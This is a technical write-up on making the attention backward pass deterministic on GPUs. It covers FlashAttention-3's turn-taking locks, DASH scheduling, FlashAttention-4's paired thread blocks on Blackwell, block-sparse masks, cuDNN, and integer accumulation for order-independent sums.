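FlashAttention-3 keeps one running total for each dQ tile. In deterministic mode, the thread blocks add to that total one at a time in a fixed order. This avoids the extra arithmetic of a second pass and the memory traffic of separate buffers. But a thread block that is ready before its turn has to wait, which may leave its SM idle. DASH (Qiang et al., ICLR 2026) reduces the waiting by changing the order in which thread blocks process the tiles.

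### How thread blocks take turns

In the backward pass described in *FlashAttention-3* (2024), each thread block divides its threads by job. One group loads tiles from global memory, other groups do the matrix multiplications, and a separate warp (a unit of 32 threads) adds the finished contributions to dQ. The multiplying threads leave each contribution in shared memory, signal this writer warp and go on to the next tile pair, so they don't have to stop when several thread blocks are adding to the same dQ tile.

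Deterministic mode needs a counter for each dQ tile, which starts at zero. Every thread block that contributes to the tile has a turn number, and its writer warp does the following:

1. Read the counter until it equals the block's turn number.
2. Add the contribution to the dQ tile.
3. Increase the counter by one, so that the next block can start.

In FlashAttention-3, the turns follow the order of the KV tiles. Each dQ tile is therefore ((tile 1 + tile 2) + tile 3) + …, leaving out any KV tiles that the mask excludes. An auditor's program can follow this order. Unlike FlashAttention-2's order, it depends only on the mask and the tile sizes.

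The turns must also match the order in which the GPU starts the thread blocks, or the kernel can hang. *Deterministic backward for blocksparse impl* (drisspg, 2026), a change to FlashAttention's code, includes an example with five KV tiles, two SMs and a causal mask. Suppose the turns run from the last KV tile to the first, but the GPU starts the blocks for KV tiles 1 and 2. At Q tile 3, the first turn belongs to KV tile 3. Its block can't start until an SM is free, and the two running blocks can't finish until KV tile 3's block has added its contribution, so all three wait forever. FlashAttention-3's order is safe if the GPU also starts the blocks in KV order, because each block then waits only for blocks that started before it.

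### Where the time goes

The timelines below use a simple model from Qiang and colleagues. A head has n KV tiles and n Q tiles, and n SMs take one KV tile each. Every tile pair takes c units of time to compute and r units to add to dQ. With n = 4, c = 3 and r = 1, a full mask gives this timeline for one head:

```
SM 1   111+222+333+444+
SM 2   111.+222+333+444+
SM 3   111..+222+333+444+
SM 4   111...+222+333+444+

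digit = computing with that Q tile    + = adding to dQ    . = waiting
```

All four SMs finish computing their contribution to the first dQ tile at the same moment, so three of them have to wait. After that they are staggered by one unit each, and every SM reaches the later tiles just as its turn comes. They can keep this stagger from one head to the next, so the waiting happens only once. For m heads the total time is:

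```
m · n · (c + r) + (n − 1) · r
```

A causal mask causes much more waiting. KV tile 1 contributes to all four dQ tiles and KV tile 4 only to the last. Each thread block starts with the first Q tile it needs:

```
SM 1   111+222+333+444+
SM 2   222.....+333+444+
SM 3   333..........+444+
SM 4   444...............+
```

SM 4 has computed its only contribution after 3 units but can't add it until the other three SMs have added theirs to the same tile. SM 1 processes that tile after all its others, so SM 4 waits 15 units before spending one unit on the addition. Because of the waiting, the head takes 19 units, the same as with a full mask, although it has only 10 tile pairs instead of 16.

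On real GPUs, Qiang and colleagues found that deterministic mode reduced throughput by up to 37.9 percent, which is equivalent to taking 61 percent longer. *FlashAttention-3* reports that its normal backward pass is 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast as FlashAttention-2's. In the worst case, switching from FlashAttention-2 in normal mode to FlashAttention-3 in deterministic mode therefore gains little or no speed.

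The slowdown depends heavily on the order of the turns. For one mask on a newer kernel, drisspg (2026), in *Add more optimal dk order optional arg*, measured 119 percent extra time when the turns went from the first KV tile to the last, and 33 percent in the reverse order.

### Scheduling as a graph

Qiang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance treat the choice of order as a scheduling problem. They represent the backward pass as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each tile pair contributes two arrows, one of length c for the computation and one of length r for the addition. The arrows for the tile pairs that one SM handles form a chain.

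The fixed order of addition links the chains. If SM 1 must add to a dQ tile before SM 2, an arrow of length zero runs from the end of SM 1's addition to the start of SM 2's. The arrow itself takes no time, but SM 2 can't start adding until SM 1 has finished.

The critical path is the longest route through the graph from start to finish. Its length is the minimum running time for any schedule with those dependencies, and the running time equals this minimum if every SM proceeds as soon as it can. The goal is to order the tiles and the additions so that the critical path is as short as possible.

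DASH allows only schedules in which one SM processes all the pairs of a KV tile without interruption. The totals for dK and dV can then stay in the SM's registers. If another SM took over partway through, the first would have to write both totals out and the second read them back.

Without the links between SMs, dividing the tile pairs evenly among the SMs gives the shortest possible time. A lemma in the paper specifies which links can then be added without increasing that time. It assumes that all the chains have the same sequence of arrow lengths. The depth of a point is the number of arrows before it in its own chain. As long as the graph still has no loops, adding zero-length arrows from one chain to another leaves the critical path unchanged if and only if each arrow goes from a point to one of equal or greater depth.

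To see why, let L(k) be the time at which a chain reaches depth k if it never waits. This time is the same for every chain. Suppose a new arrow goes from point u to point v:

- If u is no deeper than v, the chain containing u reaches it at time L(depth of u), which is no later than L(depth of v). The chain containing v would not have got there any sooner, so it doesn't wait. The same reasoning applies to each further arrow, because none of the earlier ones delayed anything.
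- If u is deeper than v, the chain containing v can't continue until L(depth of u), which is later than L(depth of v). The chain still has just as much work left after v, and it had no time to spare, so the whole computation finishes later.

For attention, this means that two SMs should never work on the same Q tile in the same slot, where a slot is the time for one computation and one addition. The additions to each dQ tile should also follow the order of the slots. An SM starts the addition of slot k at depth 2k − 1 and finishes it at depth 2k. If SM 1 adds to a dQ tile in slot k and SM 2 adds to it next in slot k′, the arrow goes from depth 2k to depth 2k′ − 1. The arrow causes no delay only if 2k ≤ 2k′ − 1, which means that k′ is greater than k, since both are whole numbers.

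FlashAttention-3's order breaks this rule. Under a full mask, all the SMs work on Q tile 1 in the first slot, on Q tile 2 in the second, and so on.

### Reversing the Q tiles

The simplest DASH schedule is for causal masks and processes the Q tiles in descending order. The last Q tile needs contributions from every KV tile, so all the SMs can start on it together. An SM whose KV tile has fewer Q tiles to process finishes early and moves to the next head. In the timeline below, digits are the Q tiles of one head, and the letters a to d are Q tiles 1 to 4 of the next.

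```
SM 1   444+333+222+111+ddd+
SM 2   444.+333+222+ddd+ccc+
SM 3   444..+333+ddd+ccc+bbb+
SM 4   444...+ddd+ccc+bbb+aaa+
```

The SMs swap roles between the two heads. SM 4 has the shortest KV tile of the first head and the longest of the second, while SM 1 has the reverse. Each SM therefore processes five tile pairs over the two heads. As under a full mask, the only waits come at the start, and the stagger that they create lasts through all the later heads. For an even number of heads, the total time is:

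```
m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2 + (n − 1) · r
```

This schedule also breaks the lemma's rule, because all the SMs start on the same Q tile, but the resulting delay is short and happens only once. It keeps the order of additions to dQ but reverses the order for dK and dV. The last bits of dK and dV can therefore differ from those of the original kernel, so a replay has to use the same schedule as the original run.

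Reversing the turns instead of the Q tiles would also prevent the long waits within a causal head. In the four-tile example, each SM starts with the Q tile on the diagonal of the table. If the turns run from the last KV tile to the first, each SM is also the first to add to its starting Q tile, so no SM waits within the head. The newer kernel that drisspg worked on uses this order for causal masks, and starts the short KV tiles first to avoid the deadlock. It still loses around 20 to 30 percent, so the waits in this simple model are not the only source of overhead. One possible reason is that the longest KV tiles start last, when some SMs may have nothing left to do.

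### Shifting the Q tiles

For full masks, DASH gives each SM a different starting point. SM 1 starts with Q tile 1, SM 2 with Q tile 2, and so on. Each SM then goes through the tiles in order and returns to tile 1 after the last one:

| Slot | SM 1 | SM 2 | SM 3 | SM 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
| 2 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q1 |
| 3 | Q3 | Q4 | Q1 | Q2 |
| 4 | Q4 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |

The paper's text describes each SM as cycling through KV blocks in this way. That must be a slip, because each SM has to stay with one KV tile, and the accompanying figure's caption correctly refers to Q tiles.

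No row of the table contains the same Q tile twice, so no two SMs add to the same dQ tile in the same slot. The additions to each dQ tile follow the order of the slots. For dQ tile 3, the order is KV tile 3, then 2, 1 and 4, and for dQ tile j, it is j, j − 1, …, 1, n, n − 1, …, j + 1. An auditor's program could still follow this order, but it would need to know that the kernel used the shift.

The SMs never wait, so the total time falls to m · n · (c + r). This is the total work divided by the number of SMs, so no schedule can be faster in this model. Qiang and colleagues took the idea from systems that split one long sequence among several GPUs. The GPUs pass blocks of keys and values around a ring so that each works on a different block at any time.

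Shifting works only if all the thread blocks in the cycle run at the same time. In slot 2, SM 1 can't add to dQ tile 2 until SM 2 has done so, SM 2 depends on SM 3 in the same way, and so on around the cycle. If there were more KV tiles than SMs, some blocks would wait for others that had not started, and the kernel would hang. The DASH paper assumes equal numbers of KV tiles and SMs, and says that heads can be split or grouped to make the model fit other cases. A kernel could, for example, shift within groups of KV tiles that run together, with each group finishing its additions to a dQ tile before the next group starts adding to it.

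### Pairing long and short tiles

A causal mask gives the KV tiles different amounts of work, so the chains are unequal and the lemma doesn't apply directly. Symmetric shift scheduling solves this by giving each SM one long tile and one short one. With four tiles, one SM takes KV tiles 1 and 4, and another takes KV tiles 2 and 3. Each then has five tile pairs. The researchers' rules give the following schedule for one head on two SMs:

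| Slot | SM A | SM B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KV1 with Q3 | KV2 with Q4 |
| 2 | KV1 with Q4 | KV2 with Q3 |
| 3 | KV1 with Q1 | KV2 with Q2 |
| 4 | KV1 with Q2 | KV3 with Q4 |
| 5 | KV4 with Q4 | KV3 with Q3 |

In the first two slots, the SMs process the square where the first half of the KV tiles meets the second half of the Q tiles. The mask removes nothing from this square, so a plain shift works. Two triangles remain, one with the early Q tiles for KV tiles 1 and 2, and the other with the late Q tiles for KV tiles 3 and 4. The SMs go down through the first triangle, starting on the diagonal, and then up through the second. Together the two triangles fit into a square, which the SMs process with another shift.

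Each SM finishes one KV tile before it starts the next, and the two SMs never use the same Q tile in the same slot. With four SMs, two heads can run side by side and finish in five slots. The total time is m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2, which is again the total work divided by the number of SMs.

### Comparing the schedules

With eight heads, four tiles, c = 3, r = 1 and a causal mask, the formulas give these times:

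| Schedule | Calculation | Total time | Share of SM time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 8 · 4 · 4 + 3 | 131 | 61% |
| Descending Q tiles | 8 · 5 · 4 / 2 + 3 | 83 | 96% |
| Symmetric shift | 8 · 5 · 4 / 2 | 80 | 100% |

The paper uses an approximation to reach the FlashAttention-3 figure. It first multiplies the time for one head by the number of heads and adds a startup time. One head takes 19 units, so this gives 8 × 19 = 152 units plus startup. It then replaces this expression with m · n · (c + r) + (n − 1) · r, which gives 131. The difference is too large for the second expression to be an approximation of the first.

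SM 1 finishes its part of the first head after 16 units and can start the next head immediately. If each SM takes the same KV tile in every head, SM 1 works without a break for 8 × 16 = 128 units, and the other SMs need 3 more units for the last additions, so eight heads take exactly 131 units. They would take 152 units if every SM had to wait for the whole head to finish before starting the next.

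Under the model, symmetric shifting would make the causal kernel almost twice as fast for long sequences. The ratio between the main terms of the two formulas is 2n / (n + 1), or 1.98 for 128 tiles. The real gain is much smaller, partly because FlashAttention-3's scheduler already mixes tiles from different heads, so fewer of the blocks running at once need to add to the same dQ tile.

The model also leaves out the separate writer warp, so each SM must finish its addition before it starts the next tile pair. The real kernel can do both at once. Shared memory limits how far the multiplying threads can get ahead. If there is room for only one dQ contribution, they have to stop when the next one is ready and the writer is still waiting. The overlap can therefore hide a wait about as long as one computation, but not the long waits under a causal mask. Qiang and colleagues say they intended the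 model to help find better schedules, not to predict running times.

### Results on H800 GPUs

The researchers built the schedules into FlashAttention-3 and tested them on H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. They used random bfloat16 inputs totaling 16,384 tokens, divided into sequences of 512 to 16,384 tokens. The model width was 2,048, which gives 32 heads with a head dimension of 64 or 16 heads with a dimension of 128. The best schedule was up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode.

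| Mask | Head dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 64 and 128 | Shifting was faster at most lengths but slightly slower than the baseline at 16,384 tokens |
| Causal | 64 | Symmetric shifting was fastest; descending order gained little on short sequences |
| Causal | 128 | Descending order was faster than symmetric shifting |

With a causal mask, both schedules were faster than the baseline in every test. Descending order helped only slightly at a head dimension of 64 because of how the existing scheduler mixes heads. Smaller heads take up less of the L2 cache, so the scheduler can keep many of them in progress with only one or two tiles each. Thread blocks then rarely wait for one another, so reversing the Q tiles saves little time.

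At a head dimension of 128, symmetric shifting runs short of registers. The running totals already fill many of them, and tracking the more complicated order takes about 10 more per thread. Profiling showed that the kernel exceeded the hardware limit, so the compiler moves some values to much slower memory, which is called spilling. The resulting delays outweigh the benefit of the better schedule. Descending order avoids the problem because it needs less bookkeeping. In the model, it takes only 4 percent longer than symmetric shifting for the four-tile example, so even a little spilling is enough to reverse the ranking. The researchers expect symmetric shifting to do better on newer GPUs such as Blackwell, which have more memory close to the multiplication units.

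The DASH paper attributes the slight loss at 16,384 tokens under a full mask to the time SMs take to signal to one another. The arrows between chains have zero length in the model, but a real signal has to go through the L2 cache. On these GPUs the cache is split into segments, and access takes about 200 clock cycles for a nearby segment and over 500 for a distant one. With 128 keys per tile, a head of 16,384 tokens occupies 128 SMs, so many of the signals have to travel far.

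This explanation may be incomplete. At the H100's peak speed, an SM does about 4,096 operations per clock cycle, so the five matrix products for a pair of 128-row tiles with a head dimension of 128 take at least 5,120 cycles. In the shift schedule, an SM that adds to a dQ tile in one slot must signal the next SM before that SM finishes computing in the following slot. That should leave thousands of cycles for a signal that takes a few hundred. Latency would matter only if some SMs had already fallen behind schedule. This may well happen, because in a ring of 128 SMs that all depend on one another, one late SM can delay the rest.

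The model also predicts very little benefit from shifting under a full mask. The baseline waits only once, for (n − 1) · r units. With 128 tiles, 16 heads, c = 3 and r = 1, that is 127 units out of more than 8,000, or about 1.5 percent. A small added overhead could cancel that gain.

But measurements on whole transformer blocks (single layers of a model) suggest that the gain at shorter lengths is larger than this. The researchers tested several full-mask models, including the image segmentation model SAM-huge and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, on batches of 16 sequences of 4,096 tokens. DASH made a block's combined forward and backward passes about 4 percent faster. For a model with 16 heads, the model of waiting predicts a gain of only about 0.4 percent in the attention kernel itself.

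The thread blocks probably lose their stagger from time to time and have to wait again. If they lost it after every head, a head with 32 KV tiles would take 32 · 4 + 31 = 159 units instead of 128, or 24 percent longer. A real kernel could fall anywhere between these two extremes, and that range is large enough to account for the measured gain.

In tests with causal masks and one sequence of 8K, 16K or 32K tokens, blocks from Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B ran 2 to 10 percent faster. By a rough count of operations for a model as wide as Llama 3 8B, attention's backward pass is 12 percent of the normal work at 8K tokens and 31 percent at 32K. If deterministic mode makes that pass take 61 percent longer, its share of the time rises to 17 and 42 percent. Speeding up the kernel by a factor of 1.28 would then make the whole block about 4 percent faster at 8K and 10 percent faster at 32K,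 so the reported range is consistent with the kernel results. The average gain across all the models was around 5 percent, which the researchers say matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

### The overhead that remains

All of these gains are relative to FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, whereas the target of under 5 percent concerns the gap to the normal kernel.

Dividing the worst-case running time by the best speedup gives a rough estimate of the remaining overhead: 1.61 / 1.28 = 1.26, or 26 percent. This is only an illustration, because the largest slowdown and the largest speedup may come from different masks, head dimensions or sequence lengths. If they do, the worst remaining overhead could be higher.

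It could also be much lower in other settings. Achanta measured an average overhead of 24 percent on an H100, and a speedup of 1.24 / 1.05 = 1.18 would reduce that to the target of 5 percent. The best DASH speedup is larger than this, but schedules can save only the time that thread blocks spend waiting, so the largest speedups probably occur where the overhead is highest. Settling the question would require timing the DASH kernels and FlashAttention-3's normal mode with the same inputs on the same GPU.

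## FlashAttention-4's deterministic mode on Blackwell GPUs

FlashAttention-4 has a new backward kernel for Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA GPUs after Hopper. In its deterministic mode, thread blocks still take turns adding to each dQ tile. But Blackwell lets pairs of thread blocks combine their contributions before adding them, which halves the number of turns.

### What changed in the hardware

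The B200, a Blackwell GPU for data centres, has 148 SMs. The tensor cores in each SM do 8,192 operations per clock cycle, twice as many as on Hopper. But each SM can still read only 128 bytes from shared memory and compute 16 exponentials per cycle. In an attention kernel, the tensor cores can therefore sit idle while they wait for data or exponentials.

Each SM also has 256 KB of tensor memory, a new kind of storage. Blackwell's tensor cores write their results there, whereas Hopper's write to registers, which the running totals for dK and dV already fill. One Blackwell instruction covers a tile 128 rows high, up from 64 on Hopper. A thread can start a matrix product and do other work while it runs. Zadouri and colleagues use this to compute the dQ and dK products of one tile pair at the same time as the softmax weights of the next.

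Tensor memory can hold four 128 × 128 tiles of 32-bit numbers. The backward pass produces five tiles (S, dP, dV, dK and dQ), so dK and dV keep their own space and the other three share the remaining space.

Finally, two thread blocks on nearby SMs can carry out one matrix product together. Each block keeps half of the result in its own tensor memory and loads only half of the second input, and the hardware reads both halves. This reduces the load on shared memory, as the researchers' cycle counts for one tile pair with a head dimension of 128 show:

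| Cycles per SM | Single blocks | Paired blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Five matrix products | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Shared memory: reading inputs | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| Shared memory: storing dS | 256 | 256 |
| Shared memory: exchanging dS | 0 | 384 |
| Shared memory: passing on dQ | 1,024 | 512 |
| Shared memory: total | 3,328 | 2,688 |

These parts of the SM work at the same time, so the slowest one determines the total time. With single blocks, shared memory takes 30 percent more cycles than the matrix products, and with pairs of blocks it takes 5 percent more.

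### How a pair shares its dS tiles

Pairing works easily for four of the five products but not for dQ. A paired product splits the rows of the result between the two blocks. Each row of dQ is a sum over keys, but each block holds only its own KV tile, so the blocks have to exchange data before computing dQ.

Suppose block 1 holds KV tile 1, block 2 holds KV tile 2, and both are working on Q tile i, with 128 rows in every tile:

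1. The blocks compute dS for the 128 queries. Block 1 has the part for its own 128 keys, dSᵢ₁, and block 2 has dSᵢ₂.
2. Block 1 sends the rows for queries 65 to 128 to block 2. Block 2 sends the rows for queries 1 to 64 to block 1. They do this through distributed shared memory, which lets thread blocks in the same group reach one another's shared memory.
3. Block 1 now has dS for 64 queries and all 256 keys, and block 2 has the same for the other 64 queries.
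4. In one paired product, the blocks multiply these by the keys of both tiles.
5. Each block adds its 64 rows to dQ in global memory.

Leaving out the constant α, the contributions are:

```
single blocks:  block 1 adds  dSᵢ₁ K₁              to rows 1–128
                block 2 adds  dSᵢ₂ K₂              to rows 1–128

paired blocks:  block 1 adds  dSᵢ₁ K₁ + dSᵢ₂ K₂    to rows 1–64
                block 2 adds  dSᵢ₁ K₁ + dSᵢ₂ K₂    to rows 65–128
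```

Two blocks working separately add a total of 32,768 numbers to dQ for each Q tile, while two working as a pair add 16,384. The kernel computes dP for the current Q tile before dQ for the previous one, which hides the time the pair spends exchanging data.

In deterministic mode, pairing thread blocks also halves the number of turns needed to accumulate each dQ tile. A sequence of 8,192 tokens has 64 KV tiles, so under a full mask each dQ tile needs 32 turns instead of 64, because the tensor cores have already added each pair's contributions in an order fixed by the hardware. Each block also has half as much to add per turn. In the simple timing model used for DASH, the wait at the start of a full-mask kernel would fall from 63r to 31r if each addition still took time r, or to 15.5r if it took half as long. The actual wait should be between 15.5r and 31r, since part of each turn is spent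 signalling.

Pairing changes the accumulation order, so a specification for an auditor would have to state whether the trainer used it.

### Locks and launch order

FlashAttention-4 uses the same kind of lock as FlashAttention-3, a counter for each dQ tile. It also fixes the order of additions to dK and dV in models where several query heads share keys and values.

Zadouri and colleagues say the locks take time because of memory fences as well as waiting. Before a block raises the counter, it has to issue a fence, an instruction that makes its additions visible to every other SM. The fence takes time even when no other block is waiting.

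To reduce the waiting, the kernel mixes thread blocks from different heads, as FlashAttention-3 does. For causal masks, it also runs the turns from the last KV tile to the first and starts the shortest KV tiles first, which the researchers call "shortest-processing-time-first". In the four-tile example used for FlashAttention-3, the timeline becomes:

```
KV tile 4   444+
KV tile 3   333+444+
KV tile 2   222+333+444+
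KV tile 1   111+222+333+444+

digit = computing with that Q tile    + = adding to dQ
```

No block waits, and the head takes 16 units, compared with 19 in FlashAttention-3's order. The paper describes the additions as being in descending order of query block, but this must be a mistake for KV block, because all the additions to one dQ tile belong to the same query block.

Starting with the shortest tiles can be slower when there are more tiles than SMs. With two SMs, the four tiles above take 24 units in this order, because the longest tile starts last and runs alone at the end. Starting with the longest would take 20 units, and a kernel without locks can use that order.

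The drawback is smaller on real workloads. With four sequences of 8,192 tokens and 16 heads, each SM of a B200 processes about 900 tile pairs. The longest KV tile has 64 of these pairs, so an uneven finish can add at most about 7 percent to the runtime. Any larger overhead must come mainly from the waits and fences.

### The measured cost

Zadouri and colleagues tested the deterministic mode on a B200 with a head dimension of 128, under full and causal masks. At this head dimension, their standard benchmark uses bfloat16 inputs, 16 heads, and sequences of 1K to 32K tokens, batched to total 32K tokens. The deterministic kernel reached up to 75 percent of the normal kernel's speed, so it took at least 33 percent longer.

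That comparison is with the normal kernel that uses single blocks, but a trainer would use the faster, paired kernel. By the cycle counts above, pairing could make a kernel limited by shared memory up to 3,328 / 2,688 = 1.24 times as fast. If the normal kernel gained that much, the deterministic mode's overhead relative to it would be 65 percent.

In a blog post about the same kernel, Zadouri and colleagues report a better figure of up to about 85 to 90 percent of normal throughput, or 11 to 18 percent more time. They don't give the sequence length, head dimension or mask. The paper's figure is safer for a head dimension of 128 because its test conditions are known. It also fits the 20 to 30 percent loss that drisspg reported. The introductions to the paper and to Zadouri and colleagues' MLSys 2026 conference version both include the phrase "minimal performance overhead", which is hard to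 reconcile with 33 percent.

To reach the target of under 5 percent, the deterministic kernel would have to run 1.27 times as fast as it does now if the paper's figure is right, or 1.06 to 1.12 times if the blog's is.

A higher figure than Achanta's average of 19 percent on an H100 makes sense because Blackwell's tensor cores do the arithmetic in half the time, but the additions and fences don't speed up as much.

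### Masks with gaps

Many models use masks other than full or causal ones, such as a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens, or a document mask, which separates unrelated documents that share a sequence. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* describes a tool that lets researchers define such masks in a few lines of Python. The tool lists the tile pairs with unmasked entries, and the kernel visits only those, which makes the attention block-sparse. At first, the tool's backward pass on FlashAttention-4 was not deterministic for these masks.

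A thread block can no longer work out its turn from its position. Under a causal mask, KV tile j takes turn i − j at Q tile i, counting from zero. If a mask also removes KV tile 2 from Q tile 4, this formula still gives KV tile 1 turn 3. But only KV tiles 4 and 3 add before it, so the counter stops at 2 and the kernel hangs.

In May 2026, a solution by drisspg was accepted into the official FlashAttention repository (pull request 2253). It uses a table of turns computed in advance. For each KV tile, the table lists the Q tiles that the block will visit and its turn at each one. In the example, KV tiles 4, 3 and 1 get turns 0, 1 and 2 at Q tile 4. Even with an entry for every pair of KV and Q tiles, the table takes only 16 KB per head at 8,192 tokens with 128-row tiles.

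If the kernel computed the turns as it ran, each block would have to search the lists of other KV tiles. A model's layers usually share one mask, so they can all use a single precomputed table.

Choosing a good order is harder than following one. A setting controls whether turns run from the first KV tile to the last or the reverse, and the GPU has to start the blocks in the matching order. Reverse order suits roughly causal masks. But with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, drisspg found that blocks eventually delayed one another badly even in reverse order. A program could search for the best order for each mask, but drisspg believes the problem is NP-complete, so no known method would solve every large case quickly. With such an order, the SMs would also need an extra read from global memory to determine which tile to process next.

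The table could also help replay a training run in which the trainer recorded the order of atomic additions. A kernel that reads the order of additions from a table is close to what this replay requires, if the original run recorded one order per dQ tile and the replay starts its blocks in a compatible order.

### Faster kernels and the same wait

If the time lost to waiting stays the same while the normal kernel gets faster, the overhead rises:

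```
kernel overhead = time lost to waiting / normal time
```

Colfax Research's *Optimization diaries* describes a later improvement to FlashAttention-4's backward pass at a head dimension of 64. The matrix products are half as large as at 128, but the softmax work for each tile pair stays the same, so the tensor cores are often idle. On long sequences, the kernel reached only 30 to 37 percent of the B200's peak speed, compared with about 55 percent at 128.

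Smaller heads also leave a quarter of tensor memory empty. In the old layout, the weights P overwrote the scores S, and dS overwrote dP. Eight warps therefore had to synchronize several times per tile pair so that none overwrote values another still needed. Colfax Research moved P and dS into the empty space and removed these synchronizations. The tensor cores can now start computing the next tile's scores before the warps finish the current softmax.

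The change doesn't affect the accumulation order, and in deterministic mode the new kernel gives the same bits as the old one. A trainer could therefore switch to it, or replay an old run with it, without failing an audit. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Mask | Mode | Query heads / key-value heads | Sequence length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Normal | 32 / 32 | 32K | 731 | 841 |
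| Full | Normal | 32 / 8 | 16K | 840 | 903 |
| Full | Deterministic | 32 / 32 | 16K | 709 | 774 |
| Causal | Normal | 32 / 32 | 32K | 705 | 808 |
| Causal | Normal | 32 / 8 | 16K | 750 | 842 |
| Causal | Deterministic | 32 / 32 | 16K | 664 | 725 |

No normal row has the same number of heads and sequence length as a deterministic row, so the table gives only a rough estimate of the overhead. After the change, the overhead is 9 to 17 percent with a full mask and 11 to 16 percent with a causal mask, depending on which normal row is the baseline. These ranges are close to the blog post's 11 to 18 percent, so that figure may have come from a head dimension of 64.

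A wider test of 124 configurations gives better evidence of the trend. On average, the normal kernel became 1.13 times as fast and the deterministic kernel became 1.05 times as fast. If the deterministic kernel's average overhead had been 15 percent before, it would now be about 24 percent.

A fixed wait would explain only part of that rise. If the normal kernel took 100 units of time and waiting added 15, the improvement would cut the total from 115 to about 103.5, a speedup of 1.11. The measured speedup of 1.05 suggests that the waits grew. When thread blocks finish computing sooner but the queue for dQ moves no faster, they wait longer, which offsets some of the time saved. Colfax Research identifies this queue as the bottleneck in deterministic mode and recommends extending paired blocks to a head dimension of 64, which would halve the number of additions.

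### NVIDIA's cuDNN

cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, also has a deterministic attention backward pass. Its *Release Notes* list it for Blackwell from version 9.18.0 in 16-bit formats and from 9.19.0 in 8-bit formats. The setting is off by default. According to the *Attention* page of the documentation, it gives bitwise-identical results across runs but "may be slower".

Neither NVIDIA document reports a measured overhead for cuDNN's deterministic mode. The normal kernel's backward pass on Blackwell became 7 to 25 percent faster in version 9.16.0 and another 5 to 10 percent faster in 9.18.0. Zadouri and colleagues say recent versions perform about as well as FlashAttention-4. If cuDNN's deterministic mode also makes blocks wait in turn, its overhead could be similar to FlashAttention-4's, but only timing it directly would confirm this.

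Support for larger heads is less clear. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 9.23.0 added a backward pass for a head dimension of 256 that uses paired thread blocks, but the notes don't call it deterministic. The word "deterministic" appears in an automated review of Lakhani (2026), *Enable D=256 BWD cuDNN fused attn for Blackwell CC 10.x*, which proposes using the new kernel in one of NVIDIA's training libraries. The notes up to version 9.28.1 mention no further work on deterministic attention.

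For an auditor, the unknown order in which cuDNN adds contributions to dQ may be a bigger problem than its speed. The source code is closed, and NVIDIA has documented only that the library uses the FlashAttention-2 algorithm. Replays would match the published hashes, but nobody could recompute sampled entries of dQ in a zero-knowledge proof until NVIDIA published the order or someone worked it out from tests.

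## Addition that gives the same result in any order

According to *TurboPairFormer* (2026), a sum across thread blocks repeats exactly only if the kernel fixes the order of addition or uses arithmetic in which order has no effect. Order has no effect in integer addition because there is no rounding, so (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). If thread blocks convert their contributions to dQ into integers, each block can add its contribution atomically as soon as it is ready.

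### Three contributions in two orders

Suppose three thread blocks contribute 8, 0.004 and 0.004 to one entry of dQ, in a number format that keeps three significant decimal digits:

```
floating point
  (8.00 + 0.004) + 0.004  =  8.00 + 0.004  =  8.00
  8.00 + (0.004 + 0.004)  =  8.00 + 0.008  =  8.01

integers, in units of 0.001
  (8000 + 4) + 4  =  8004 + 4  =  8008
  8000 + (4 + 4)  =  8000 + 8  =  8008
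```

In the first floating-point sum, rounding removes each small contribution as it is added. In the second, the two small contributions are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the total. The integer total is 8008 in either order, and the kernel converts it to 8.008 and rounds once, to 8.01.

In units of 0.01, the three integers would be 800, 0 and 0. The total would still be the same in every order, but the unit is too large to represent the small contributions. A unit that is too small causes overflow. If the integers can't exceed 9,999, then in units of 0.0001 even the first contribution doesn't fit, because it becomes 80,000. GPU integers normally wrap around when they overflow, and wrap-around addition doesn't depend on order either. An overflowing kernel would therefore compute the same wrong gradient every time, so comparing repeated runs would not reveal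 the mistake.

### Choosing the unit in advance

All the thread blocks must use the same unit, set before the first addition. Tensor cores do not meet this requirement. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, they align a group of products and the running total to the largest number among them, cut off the digits outside a fixed-width window, and add what remains as integers. The order within a group has no effect, but the window moves as the running total changes, so adding the groups in a different order can change the result.

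A single unit for the whole training run would be a poor fit, because gradients differ in size between layers and change as training proceeds. Finding the largest contribution first would mean computing all of them twice. Achanta instead calculates an upper bound from numbers that are cheap to measure. Leaving out the constant α, an entry of dQ is:

```
dQᵢc = Σⱼ dSᵢⱼ Kⱼc      with  dSᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ (dOᵢ · Vⱼ − Dᵢ)
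```

The weights Pᵢⱼ in a row are positive and sum to 1. The absolute values of the terms therefore can't add up to more than the largest |dOᵢ · Vⱼ − Dᵢ| times the largest entry of K. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the length of Vⱼ is at most √d times its largest entry. This gives the bound:

```
B = (max‖dOᵢ‖ · √d · max|V| + max|Dᵢ|) · max|K|
```

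A short preliminary kernel finds these maxima for each sequence and key-value head. A maximum doesn't depend on order, so every thread block gets the same B. The kernel also raises the bound by about 1.6 percent to allow for the rounding of P and dS to bfloat16.

It then picks a power of two as the scale, so that B is at most 2³⁰ units. Rounding to a whole number adds at most half a unit to each contribution. With C contributions, the total is at most 2³⁰ + C/2, which fits in a signed 32-bit integer for any realistic C. The total rounding error is less than C · B / 2³⁰. For 64 KV tiles, that is B / 2²⁴, about the error of a single 32-bit floating-point addition near B.

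Converting the dQ contributions to integers takes little extra work. The kernel already computes exp(S − L) to recover the weights P, and including the scale in the exponent gives scaled weights without a separate multiplication. The tensor cores then output contributions that are already scaled. One instruction rounds each contribution to an integer, and a final kernel divides the totals by the scale.

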